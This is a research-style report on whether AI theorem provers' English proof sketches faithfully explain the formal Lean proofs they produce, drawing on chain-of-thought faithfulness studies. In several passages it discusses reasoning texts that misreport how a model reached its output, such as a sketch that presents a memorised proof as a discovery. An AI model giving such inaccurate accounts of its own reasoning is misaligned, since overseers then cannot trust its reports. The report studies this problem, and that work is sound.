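# Natural-language proof sketches and the formal proofs of AI provers: does the sketch explain the proof?

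## From a sketch in English to a proof checked by Lean

An AI theorem prover is a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, which is strict enough for another program to check every step. Today a large language model, or several working together, writes the proofs, mostly in Lean 4. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its users have built a large library of formal mathematics called Mathlib.

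Language models have long handled mathematics better in English than in Lean, so provers usually begin in English. The model works through the problem in words and formulas, chooses a plan, and then writes the Lean proof. In this report, the *sketch* is the English part, whether it is a tidy plan or a page of trial and error. The *chain of thought* is everything the model writes before its final output, so it contains the sketch. The *formal proof* is the Lean code.

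Lean checks only the code, not the English sketch. This matters because a formal proof can run to several thousand lines, so someone who wants to know why a theorem holds will read the sketch instead. Judging whether the sketch explains the proof that Lean checked requires some knowledge of what Lean checks and how provers write both the sketch and the code.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, checks rule by rule that the finished object has the type the theorem states. A theorem counts as proved only after the kernel has accepted its proof. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about proof assistants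 in general. The rest of Lean is large and may well have bugs, but if a bug there produces a bad proof object, the kernel will reject it, as long as the kernel itself is sound.

People and models almost always write *tactics*, commands that each build a piece of the proof object, instead of writing the object by hand. Lean keeps track of the open goals, and a tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Some tactics take one small step, such as `rw`, which uses an equation to replace one expression with another. Others search for an argument. `linarith` tries to derive a contradiction by adding up known inequalities and the negation of the goal, `nlinarith` also tries multiplying them together, and `omega` settles linear arithmetic over the integers. A person or model can write `linarith` without knowing which inequalities it will use, and the source file won't list them.

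Jiang and colleagues use a small example that works just as well in Lean. The task is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. In English: the square (a − 5/28)² is never negative; multiply it by 28 and expand, and you get 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28; since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows. A Lean version might start like this:

```lean
theorem quad (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
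  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
  linarith
```

`have` states an intermediate claim and gives it a name that later lines can use. `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts as the proof of anything, with a warning. A proof with the claims in place but their proofs missing is a *skeleton*. If the skeleton compiles, the theorem follows from the two claims, which are still unproved. To complete the proof, a prover replaces the first `sorry` with `exact sq_nonneg _`, which cites Mathlib's theorem that squares are never negative, and the second with `nlinarith [h1]`.

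The single line `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 5 / 28)]` also proves the theorem, without a skeleton, and the kernel accepts either version. A reader of the shorter version learns that the square of a − 5/28 matters but has to work out the rest.

A finished proof can't contain `sorry`, even a hidden one. Vals AI enforces this in *ProofBench*, a benchmark of formal proofs at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every assumption a proof rests on. A leftover `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`, and the proof scores zero. Vals AI accepts `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as on the kernel.

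### From an English draft to a skeleton

Jiang and colleagues developed the method that later provers adapted, posting it in October 2022 and publishing it at the ICLR conference in 2023. They used Isabelle, an older proof assistant with unusually good automation. Their terms can be confusing because they call the sketch an "informal draft" and the skeleton a "formal sketch".

The pipeline starts with a draft in English, written by a human in one set of runs and by a language model in the others. The models were OpenAI's Codex and three sizes of Minerva, which Google had trained on mathematical text, and each produced 100 drafts per problem. Nothing checks the drafts at this point. Jiang and colleagues require only that a draft be useful for the next stage, not that it be correct.

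Codex then turns the draft into a skeleton. Its prompt contains three of the 20 worked examples that the researchers prepared by hand. In these examples, pieces of the draft appear as comments in the code, each just before the formal lines that translate it. Codex imitates this format, so its skeletons also contain English comments, which Isabelle skips when it checks a file.

Last, the system tries to prove each open claim automatically. It starts with eleven standard tactics, with a limit of ten seconds. If none of them works, it runs Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends the claim to a set of outside provers, with a limit of two minutes. The attempt fails if any claim remains unproved.

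Of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition mathematics, the automation alone proved 20.9%. It proved 39.3% with skeletons built on human drafts and 38.9% with skeletons built on drafts from the largest Minerva model. When Jiang and colleagues changed the examples so that Codex wrote complete proofs, with no gaps for the automation, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.3%. The automation, which does not receive the draft as input, therefore did a good part of the detailed proving.

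One of the solved problems, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n. Minerva's draft applies the Euclidean algorithm for two lines, reaches gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1, and concludes that the original two numbers have no common factor. Codex turned each of these steps into a formal claim. The draft covers the final inference in half a sentence, while Isabelle's automation proved it with a call to Z3, an outside solver, and a dozen named facts, one of them about binary numerals. The draft includes none of these details, and a human reader probably wouldn't want them there.

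(The pipeline solved this problem from Minerva's draft and failed on it from the human proof. Jiang and colleagues suspect that human proofs sometimes leave gaps too wide for the automation. A proof that suits a person and a proof that suits Sledgehammer can differ in how big a step they take.)

### One model that writes both texts

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (April 2025), Ren, Shao and colleagues applied the method to Lean and used it to generate training data. They first gave DeepSeek-V3, their company's general-purpose model, a theorem in Lean and prompted it to analyse the problem in English, break the proof into smaller steps, and state each step in Lean. They told it to leave out the details because general-purpose models of the time struggled to write complete Lean proofs. The model produced English reasoning that ended in a skeleton of `have` statements, each with `sorry` in place of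 a proof.

The pipeline then turns each `have` in the skeleton into a separate lemma, with the earlier claims as its hypotheses. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, searches for a proof of each lemma. If it finds them all, the pipeline inserts them into the skeleton to give a complete formal proof of the original theorem.

For training, Ren and colleagues picked problems that the small prover could not solve in one go but whose pieces it had all solved. They appended each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's original chain of thought, which gave them hundreds of examples in which a passage of English leads up to a checked proof. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the English before the proof existed, and the small prover proved the lemmas, though each example reads as if it had one author. The English can therefore describe the plan, but not how the small prover carried it out.

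The reasoning can also be written after the proof. Ren and colleagues contrast their method with that of Kimina-Prover, another prover of the same period. Its makers collected complete formal proofs together with informal ones, then had a general-purpose model write the intermediate thinking, which appears before the formal proof in the training examples.

The next step was to train a single model with 671 billion parameters on these examples and on Lean proofs without any reasoning. It can write both the English and the Lean by itself, or only the Lean when the prompt asks for code alone. The model then went through reinforcement learning. In each round, it attempted each of 256 theorems 32 times. An attempt earned 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 if not, and training shifted the model towards the attempts that did better than the others on the same theorem. Apart from an extra reward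 early in training for keeping the planned lemmas, the reward did not depend on the English, so a verified proof earned 1 whether the sketch before it was clear or muddled.

Ren and colleagues print one complete output, and it's worth going through because it is what a reader of such a prover would actually get. The problem, from the 1992 Olympiad, concerns integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p−1)(q−1)(r−1) divides pqr − 1. The theorem says that (p, q, r) must be (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The sketch calls the quotient k, argues that k is at most 3, and works through k = 1, 2 and 3. In outline this is a good proof. In detail it is messy. The text interrupts itself with "Wait, no" twice, and in the case k = 3, p = 3 it factors an expression and gets a product of −47 where the right value is 20. (Neither value allows a solution, so the slip does no harm.) A numbered plan then restates the argument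 without the detours, and after it comes the skeleton, whose body opens with these lines:

```lean
have h₂ : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
have h₃ : q ≥ 3 := by sorry
have h₄ : r ≥ 4 := by sorry
have h₅ : (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) ∨ (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15) := by sorry
```

The quotient k from the sketch does not appear in the skeleton. The skeleton's first three claims follow immediately from 1 < p < q < r, and the fourth restates the theorem, so the entire difficulty is left in one gap. The complete Lean proof fills that gap by introducing k, showing that it is at most 3, and splitting into three cases. The model therefore did not drop its plan, although comparing the sketch with the skeleton alone would suggest that it had.

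At release, the model proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@8192, which counts a problem as proved if at least one of 8,192 sampled proofs checks. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. These results were records in April 2025 but are far behind the current ones.

### Provers in 2026

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a sketch and a proof in one pass, and if the proof fails, the next attempt starts from scratch. The main change since then is that newer systems are agents that run Lean many times while working on a problem, read the error messages and revise their work.

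*HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which combines a general-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best runs), a specialised prover, Lean, and a search engine for Mathlib. The specialised prover first tries to prove the theorem directly, up to four times. If it fails, the general-purpose model looks up relevant theorems, writes a detailed proof in English, and turns it into a skeleton, which it corrects until Lean reports no errors. The specialised prover then tries to prove each claim in the skeleton, again up to four times.

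When those fail, the general-purpose model has to judge whether the claim is true and whether the Lean version states it correctly. (A common trap is that subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.) If it finds a fault, the system uses the criticism to write a new skeleton. If the claim looks right but hard, the general-purpose model briefly tries to prove it. After enough failures, the system writes an English proof and a skeleton for that claim, then repeats the process for the claims in the new skeleton.

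It is no longer obvious which text is "the sketch" of such a proof. There is an English proof of the theorem, possibly written after the system abandoned earlier ones, and another for each claim that had to be split. There may also be no English proof at all. One version of Hilbert runs its specialised prover in a mode that skips the reasoning, so when a direct attempt succeeds, no English precedes the formal proof.

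In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) also uses the skeleton as a fallback. To generate training data, the team has the model first try a whole proof and repair it with Lean's feedback. The model writes a skeleton only if that fails. The skeleton states helper lemmas without proof before the theorem and uses them in the main proof. Checking a file with Lean gives PASS, SORRY or FAIL. A skeleton must get SORRY, which means that it has no errors but is incomplete, and a finished proof must get PASS. With at most 220 attempts per problem, the model solved 41.5% of PutnamBench in March 2026, which the team reports as the best result for a model with open weights.

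Specialised training may matter less than it did. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework that lets general-purpose models write Lean proofs. As of October 29, 2026, Vals AI lists four systems that proved all 100 of ProofBench's private test problems. Three are general-purpose models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1), and the fourth is Aleph, a dedicated prover from the company Logical Intelligence. The language models get each problem in English and in Lean, with no informal proof. They have 40 turns to search Mathlib and run code, and they submit once.

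PutnamBench is full as well, at least by the winner's account. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports 672 of 672 problems as of August 25, 2026. Hilbert had solved 462 of 660, and Aleph's own total stood at 637 in December 2025, according to Logical Intelligence. (In 28 of the problems the formal statement turned out not to match the English one, and Aleph proposed corrections, which the benchmark's maintainers accepted.)

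Lean's own leaderboard is still hard enough to distinguish the top provers. Its formalization problems, such as proving that Milnor's exotic 7-sphere exists, are hard but mostly have known proofs. At the start of June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover was in first place with 45 problems solved. In late November, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover was first with 264. The upward trend is clear enough, although the two counts aren't directly comparable because the set of problems has probably grown in between.

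Aleph's PutnamBench proofs average 924 lines and about 18 lemmas, and the longest has 7,598 lines. The system called Lean an average of 2,538 times per proof. For one problem from the 2025 Putnam, Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports 7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 652 lines of Lean. Those 652 lines can hardly be more than tens of thousands of tokens, so the final proof is a tiny fraction of what the system processed.

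Two strong provers, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, make far fewer tool calls than most models on Vals AI's board. Vals AI observes that they tend to look up a specific lemma, confirm it in Lean and submit. But even agents that make few calls revise their proofs, so the old way of counting attempts no longer works. In Xue and Zhu's thread (2026) on the Lean community's chat forum, one participant wrote that the k in pass@k, the number of attempts, is "not really a well-defined number anymore". A prover that compiles its proof thirty times before submitting it could be said to have made one attempt or thirty. Revision can also make a sketch inaccurate. If the model changed its approach after the tenth error message, the plan it wrote at the start may describe a proof that it never finished.

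The score measures none of this. The maintainers of Lean's leaderboard say they are not testing for readable code; a solution only has to be correct and pass their automatic comparison. ProofBench grades the submitted proof. DeepSeek's main training reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. Lean checks only the code, so its verdict would be the same if every English sentence these systems wrote on the way to a finished proof were deleted. A passed check therefore doesn't test whether the sketch explains the proof.

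## Four things "faithful" can mean for a proof sketch

Researchers don't agree on what it means for a sketch to be "faithful". Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, call a Lean proof faithful when it follows a written proof sentence by sentence. In research on chains of thought, "faithful" usually means that the text truthfully reports how the model reached its answer, though Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, write that there is still no consensus. For provers, it helps to separate four relations between a sketch and a formal proof: correspondence, dependence, process faithfulness and explanation. A small theorem is enough to show how they differ.

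### One theorem, two arguments

Every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. Suppose that a prover writes this sketch:

> Either n is even or n is odd. If n = 2k, then n² = 4k², which leaves remainder 0. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.

It then writes this Lean proof, in which `%` means "remainder on division by":

```lean
theorem sq_mod_four (n : ℤ) : n ^ 2 % 4 = 0 ∨ n ^ 2 % 4 = 1 := by
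  have h : n % 4 = 0 ∨ n % 4 = 1 ∨ n % 4 = 2 ∨ n % 4 = 3 := by omega
  rcases h with h | h | h | h <;> simp [pow_two, Int.mul_emod, h]
```

The `have` line lists the four possible remainders of n. `rcases` splits the proof into four cases, and `<;>` runs the same `simp` command in each. `simp` simplifies a goal with rewriting rules. Here the rules turn n² into n · n, replace each factor with its remainder, and substitute the remainder's value in that case. The products are 0, 1, 4 and 9, which leave remainders 0, 1, 0 and 1.

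The sketch and the Lean proof are both correct, but they make different arguments. The sketch introduces a number k and expands a square, with two cases. The Lean proof has four cases, doesn't use k, and relies on the rule that the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. Unlike the Lean proof, the sketch also makes it easy to see slightly more than the theorem states. Since k² + k is always even, an odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 as well.

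Mismatches like this occur in practice. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes school-level number theory problems in which the written proof narrows the range of a variable and then discusses its properties, but trying every value in the range often works better in Lean. For such problems, the system's retry prompt advises the model to ignore the written proof and enumerate the cases.

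A Lean proof can also follow the sketch:

```lean
theorem sq_mod_four' (n : ℤ) : n ^ 2 % 4 = 0 ∨ n ^ 2 % 4 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk | hk⟩ := Int.even_or_odd' n
  · left
    have h : n ^ 2 = 4 * k ^ 2 := by rw [hk]; ring
    omega
  · right
    have h : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k ^ 2 + k) + 1 := by rw [hk]; ring
    omega
```

Lean does not distinguish between the two. Mao and colleagues point out that its kernel enforces *proof irrelevance*, the principle that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal.

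### The four relations

The formal proof *corresponds* to the sketch if each step of the sketch has a counterpart in the formal proof that makes the same claim, and the counterparts depend on one another in the same way. The formal proof may contain extra steps, because written proofs skip steps that Lean requires. Correspondence depends only on the two texts, not on who wrote them or which came first. `sq_mod_four'` corresponds to the even-and-odd sketch, but `sq_mod_four` does not.

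Mao and colleagues turn this idea into five conditions and apply them to Euclid's *Elements*. The written proof must divide into segments that together cover all of it, and each segment must make a single assertion. The Lean version of every assertion and assumption must mean what the original means. The assertions must appear in Lean in their original order. If a sentence cites an earlier proposition, that proposition must appear in the Lean proof before the sentence's own claim. A script can check coverage, order and citations, while human experts judge the rest. Mao and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and consider perfect faithfulness unattainable because a Lean proof that copied every gap in Euclid would fail.

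A formal proof can follow the sketch's order but derive a claim from different premises. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the written proof derives a claim L3 from a claim L2. One version of their system proved L2 in Lean but then proved L3 from an earlier claim, L1, without using L2. This is easy to do in Lean because each `have` can draw on everything before it. The full system therefore records which steps rely on which and gives each lemma only the premises that the written proof uses. Cabral and colleagues still accept the calculation 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 as either one step or two, so whether a formal proof corresponds to the sketch depends partly on how finely someone divides the sketch.

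The formal proof *depends* on the sketch if the prover would have written a different proof, or none, had the sketch been different or absent. This is a causal claim about the prover, so comparing the two texts can't settle it. In the example, one could replace the even-and-odd sketch with one about the four remainders and see whether the cases in the Lean proof change. Provers usually sample their output randomly, so the comparison needs many runs with each sketch.

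*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes what can go wrong. Information may flow from the problem through the written reasoning to the answer, or it may go straight from the problem to the answer. The reasoning can look the same either way. The theorem about squares is a textbook fact, and a model that had seen the four-case proof often enough in training might write it after any sketch.

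Wang and colleagues tested for this difference by training small language models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, with arithmetic modulo 97. A model could learn to calculate the last number from the middle expression, or from the first expression while ignoring the middle. With error-free data, both methods produce the same correct chains, so a reader can't tell from the chains which one a model uses. They therefore replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed. In models trained on clean or nearly clean data, it did. When enough of the training examples had errors in the middle expression, the models learned to skip it, and changing it barely affected their answers.

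The sketch is *process-faithful* if it reports the computation inside the model that led to the proof. Of the four relations, this one matches the standard definition of faithful reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) defines stated reasoning as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a phrase taken from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). For a prover, the "prediction" is the Lean proof. The definition doesn't require the Lean code to repeat the sketch's steps or a reader to learn anything from the sketch.

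A sketch can be faithful even if the proof doesn't depend on it. *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness in causal terms, but the cause is the computation that the text describes, which may have happened without the text. For example, a model might choose a parity argument before writing anything and then describe that choice accurately. Deleting the description wouldn't change the proof, but the description would still be true. Lanham and colleagues also allow that reasoning can be faithful when it comes after the conclusion and unfaithful when it comes before.

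Researchers disagree about how much a truthful report may leave out. Some tests plant a hint in the prompt and count the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint affected the answer but the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any readable text has to compress what happens across a whole network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, are more sceptical about relying on these texts to interpret a model. Zaman and Srivastava have a point about the definition, because a sketch that had to list every computation could never be faithful. But an omission can still mislead. If the model copied a proof it remembered, a sketch that presents the proof as a discovery omits the most important fact about how the model produced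 it.

The sketch *explains* the formal proof if it lets a reader see why the proof works. The even-and-odd sketch explains the theorem well, but a reader won't find its k in `sq_mod_four`. A better explanation of that proof is: "The remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n, so it is enough to check four numbers." Unlike the even-and-odd sketch, this lets the reader predict that the same method works for division by 3, where the squares 0, 1 and 4 leave remainders 0, 1 and 1, and fails for division by 5, where 2² leaves remainder 4.

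None of these relations is the same as validity, which concerns only the formal proof and the formal theorem. Nor are they the same as *statement fidelity*, which means that the formal theorem says what the English problem says. *ProofBridge* (2025), which describes a system for translating theorems and proofs into Lean, makes this a separate requirement. Suppose that someone had formalised the theorem as "*some* integer has a square that leaves remainder 0 or 1". The number 0 would prove it, Lean would accept the proof, and the formal theorem would be the wrong one. (The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside correspondence, because each `have` must say what its step in the sketch says.)

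### How the relations come apart

Suppose the sketch expands (2k + 1)² as 4k² + 2k + 1 and still concludes that the remainder is 1. For k = 1 the formula gives 7 instead of 9, and 7 leaves remainder 3, so the conclusion is true but no longer follows from the expansion. Lean still accepts `sq_mod_four`, because that proof never expands (2k + 1)². It would have rejected a proof that copied the mistake, since `ring` can't prove a false equation. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a method for grading written proofs with Lean, warns that a strong prover may prove the target and ignore a local error in the text.

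The sketch may still report the model's process accurately despite the mistake, since the model may really have made the slip while working on the problem and then found the Lean proof by another route. Under the grading instructions for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for chains of thought, a text is faithful if it truthfully represents flawed but genuine reasoning.

An easy way to produce correspondence without dependence is to write the English after the proof. *Chain-of-Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model write an informal proof from finished Lean code. Every step must match an element of the code, and no Lean terms may appear. For `sq_mod_four`, a good answer would list the four remainders and square each of them. Even if the answer matched the code perfectly, it couldn't have influenced the proof, because the proof already existed.

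Such texts often end up as training data, as Kimina-Prover's did. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) report in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* that *Lean-STaR* also used a teacher model, which saw proof states with the known next tactics and added thoughts in English. A prover trained on these examples writes its thoughts first, and its proofs may well depend on them, but that is a separate fact about the trained prover. Simon and colleagues propose testing whether an idea extracted from a finished proof is useful by hiding the proof, giving a solver only the idea, and counting how often it succeeds. They have not yet run the experiment.

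A model can also be prompted to write both texts at once. *LeanPRM* (2026) prompts a model to write one English explanation for each Lean step, and not to describe a stronger argument than that line of code proves. These instructions are meant to make the English correspond to the code, but they can't show whether the model needed the English to find the code.

Dependence without correspondence happens when a sketch helps the prover, which then drops it. For example, the prover might start on the even-and-odd argument, get an error from Lean in the odd case, and split n more finely, ending with the proof `sq_mod_four`. Without the sketch, it might have tried induction and failed, so the proof depends on the sketch even though it uses none of the sketch's algebra. Agents that revise their plans make this possible on a larger scale. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a planning agent can edit the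 proof plan during the run, and the run counts as solved when the system has proved every statement in the *current* plan. An early plan can therefore shape the search without appearing in the finished file.

Dependence can also be harmful. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that hints in English improved the performance of two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially reduced that of two specialised Goedel provers. The hints clearly affected what the Goedel provers wrote.

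Last, a sketch can correspond to a proof without explaining it. Here is a line-by-line gloss of `sq_mod_four`: "By integer arithmetic, n % 4 is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Split into these four cases. In each case, simplify with the definition of a square, the remainder rule for products and the assumption of that case." Every sentence is true and matches a piece of the code. But the reader still has to multiply out the cases to see why a square never leaves remainder 2 or 3, and the gloss doesn't single out the remainder rule as the reason four cases are enough. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) first generates a sentence of this kind for each tactic, but then summarises the sentences along the structure of the proof.

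It isn't always obvious when a text is only a gloss. In *Assessing the adequacy of an LLM-generated reasoning trace*, a post on the Lean community's forum, Farooqui (2025) gives an example. The theorem says that if f is increasing and a + b ≥ 0, then f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(−a) + f(−b). The model works through a four-line Lean proof, stating for each line the goal, the tactic it chose and what should happen next. Farooqui asks whether this is a valid abstraction of the proof or too shallow to count as proof planning. The text matches the code almost perfectly, but a close match doesn't settle the question. Here the text probably does explain the proof, because it includes the whole idea, which is to compare a with −b and b with −a and then add the resulting inequalities. A 900-line proof would need a different kind of text to explain it.

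The table sets these cases side by side. "Unknown" means that the description of the case leaves the matter open.

| Case | Correspondence | Dependence | Process faithfulness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-and-odd sketch beside the four-case proof | No | Unknown | Unknown | Of the theorem, not of this proof |
| Same sketch with the wrong expansion | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Text written from the finished proof | Yes | No | Unknown | Possibly |
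| Plan that helped and was then abandoned | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Line-by-line gloss | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| *Kind of test* | Match the steps and their dependencies | Change or remove the sketch and rerun the prover | Trace and alter the computation inside the model | See what readers can do with the sketch |

### Why process faithfulness is the hardest to test

The process faithfulness column is "unknown" in every case because the cases describe texts and events, not the inside of the model. Researchers usually lack this information too. *SIFT* states that nobody can observe the true value directly. Researchers approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive cue in the prompt so they know what drove the answer, or by asking experts to audit the text.

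Lanham and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, reworded them and replaced them with dots, then checked whether the answers changed. All of these tests change the text, so they directly measure dependence. The results still bear on process faithfulness, because if the answer stays the same whatever the text says, there is little reason to trust the text as a report of the model's reasoning. A changed answer shows less, because the model may have used the text in a way that the text doesn't describe. Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation is that they had no separate way to understand the model's internal reasoning.

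*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) refines this kind of measurement by comparing the steps that an answer statistically depends on with the steps that should support it. The model's uncertainty also tended to be higher for answers that depended on the wrong steps. The comparison is more informative than a yes-or-no test of dependence, but it still measures how the output varies with the text.

A direct test has to examine the model's internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes billions of computations for every word a model writes, and some of them look nothing like written mathematics. Kantamneni and Tegmark found, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them by manipulating it. The same helix plays a causal role in multiplication and modular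 arithmetic. So when a model writes "3 · 3 = 9, which leaves remainder 1", it may have reached the 1 by a method that nobody would put in a sketch. Whether this makes the sentence unfaithful or merely incomplete depends on how detailed a report the sketch is meant to be. A sentence like "I split the numbers by parity" is better to test, because it names a choice that the model either made or didn't.

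Researchers have tested such choices in short answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. In one experiment, described in the news summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that it first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal features for "Texas" with those for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". To test the squares sketch in a similar way, researchers would find the features for "n is odd", alter them while the model writes the Lean code, and check whether the cases in the code change. They would need access to the model's internals, and a proof of several hundred lines involves many more choices than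 naming a city does.

Explanation is easier to test, but the test needs human readers. Mao and colleagues come fairly close with a blinded review, in which 14 researchers and students who knew Lean compared anonymised formalisations of the same proof by Euclid. The reviewers rated how well the steps matched and said which version they found more transparent. The review did not test whether they could use what they had read, for example to predict which line would break if the theorem changed.

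Most studies of provers therefore concern correspondence and dependence. Studying correspondence requires only the sketch and the code, which are easy to save, and a script can do part of the comparison. To study dependence, a researcher changes the sketch and reruns the prover, and Lean checks each new attempt with almost no work.

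## Whether the formal proof takes the steps the sketch names

Almost no one has published a count of how often an AI prover's formal proof follows its sketch. The two reports that come closest seem to conflict. DeepSeek's researchers found that proofs often departed from their plans, while experts who graded the finished model found only a few that did.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to the plan

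While training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues observed that the structure of its proofs "frequently diverges" from the lemmas planned in the chain of thought. So they added a *consistency reward* early in training, which penalised any proof that lacked one of the planned `have` claims. They report that requiring these claims made the model more accurate, especially on complex theorems that need several steps of reasoning.

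That could well be true, because a planned claim splits a hard goal into easier ones, and a model that drops it has to prove the whole goal at once. But Ren and colleagues give no figures for the divergence or the improvement, so "frequently" might mean a tenth of the proofs or most of them.

The reward also compares the finished proof only with the skeleton, whose `have` lines state the planned claims in Lean, and not with the English sketch. In the 1992 Olympiad problem, the skeleton's claims were three trivial bounds and a restatement of the theorem. A proof containing those four lines would have counted as consistent even if it never used the quotient k, which the whole English argument depends on.

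A proof can also include a claim without using it. Cabral and colleagues give an example from their system, ProofFlow, with its control over premises switched off. The theorem is that an arithmetic sequence with a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11 has a₅ = 17. The written proof derives the common difference d = 3 and substitutes it into a₅ = a₁ + 4d. ProofFlow proved d = 3 and the three claims leading up to it, but then proved a₅ = 17 from the theorem's assumptions and the formula for a₅, without using any of those four claims. A reward for including planned claims would still give this proof the maximum score.

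### What the FATE graders counted

The grading exercise comes from *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first posted in November 2025 that tests provers on abstract and commutative algebra. (This is Jiedong Jiang; the first author of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* is Albert Jiang.) It has two new sets of 100 problems. FATE-H is at the level of honours exams and graduate courses, and FATE-X at the level of PhD qualifying exams or harder. Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in algebra collected candidate problems from textbooks, exams and research papers, and five contributors to Mathlib wrote the Lean statements.

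The choice of subject makes it easier to check whether the formal proof follows the sketch. Proofs in this area involve more reasoning about abstract structures than calculation, so a single powerful tactic is less likely to finish the problem, and the formal proof usually has substantive steps to compare with the sketch.

Each model had 64 attempts per problem, with no feedback from Lean. Every model whose reasoning was visible wrote a full proof in English first and then turned it into Lean, though the instructions didn't require this. Mathematicians marked the English proof from one attempt per problem. Lean experts then examined the FATE-H attempts whose English proof was correct and recorded the errors in the Lean. There were 39 such attempts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 71 from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. One proof could contain several kinds of error.

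| Error in the Lean proof | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib theorem or definition that doesn't exist, or that the model misused | 35 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| Poor command of Lean itself | 36 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| Leftover `sorry`, endless repetition, unmatched brackets | 19 of 39 | 18 of 71 |
| Misalignment | 3 of 39 | 0 of 71 |

Jiang and colleagues call a formal proof misaligned when it "is inconsistent with previous mathematical reasoning". In their example, the problem is to prove that sin 1° is algebraic, meaning it is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's sketch gives the standard argument. The complex number e^(iπ/180) is a root of unity, since its 360th power is 1, so it is algebraic. The sine of 1° is a simple expression in that number and its conjugate, and sums and products of algebraic numbers are algebraic.

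The model's English argument is correct, but the model replaced it with a false one in Lean. The Lean proof doesn't mention roots of unity. Instead, the model tries to apply a Mathlib theorem about finite extensions, which would require the real numbers to be a finite-dimensional vector space over the rationals. If they were, every real number would be algebraic, but π isn't.

This case is unusually clear because the Lean argument is wrong as well as different. The definition doesn't settle whether milder differences make a proof inconsistent with the sketch, such as merging two of its steps or splitting into four cases where the sketch has two. A grader looking for contradictions could reasonably pass both.

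The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 21% for 3 out of 39, and 0% to about 5% for 0 out of 71. Part of the agreement may come from models revising their English proofs. Jiang and colleagues describe cases in which a model replaced a valid English proof with another because the first was ill-suited to Lean. A grader who compares the code with the final sketch will then find a match, because the model has already discarded the sketch that didn't fit.

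### How both reports can be right

Ren and colleagues studied a model during training, while the FATE graders examined the released version, after the consistency reward had trained it to keep its planned claims. That probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain why R1, a general reasoning model, had no misaligned proofs among 71.

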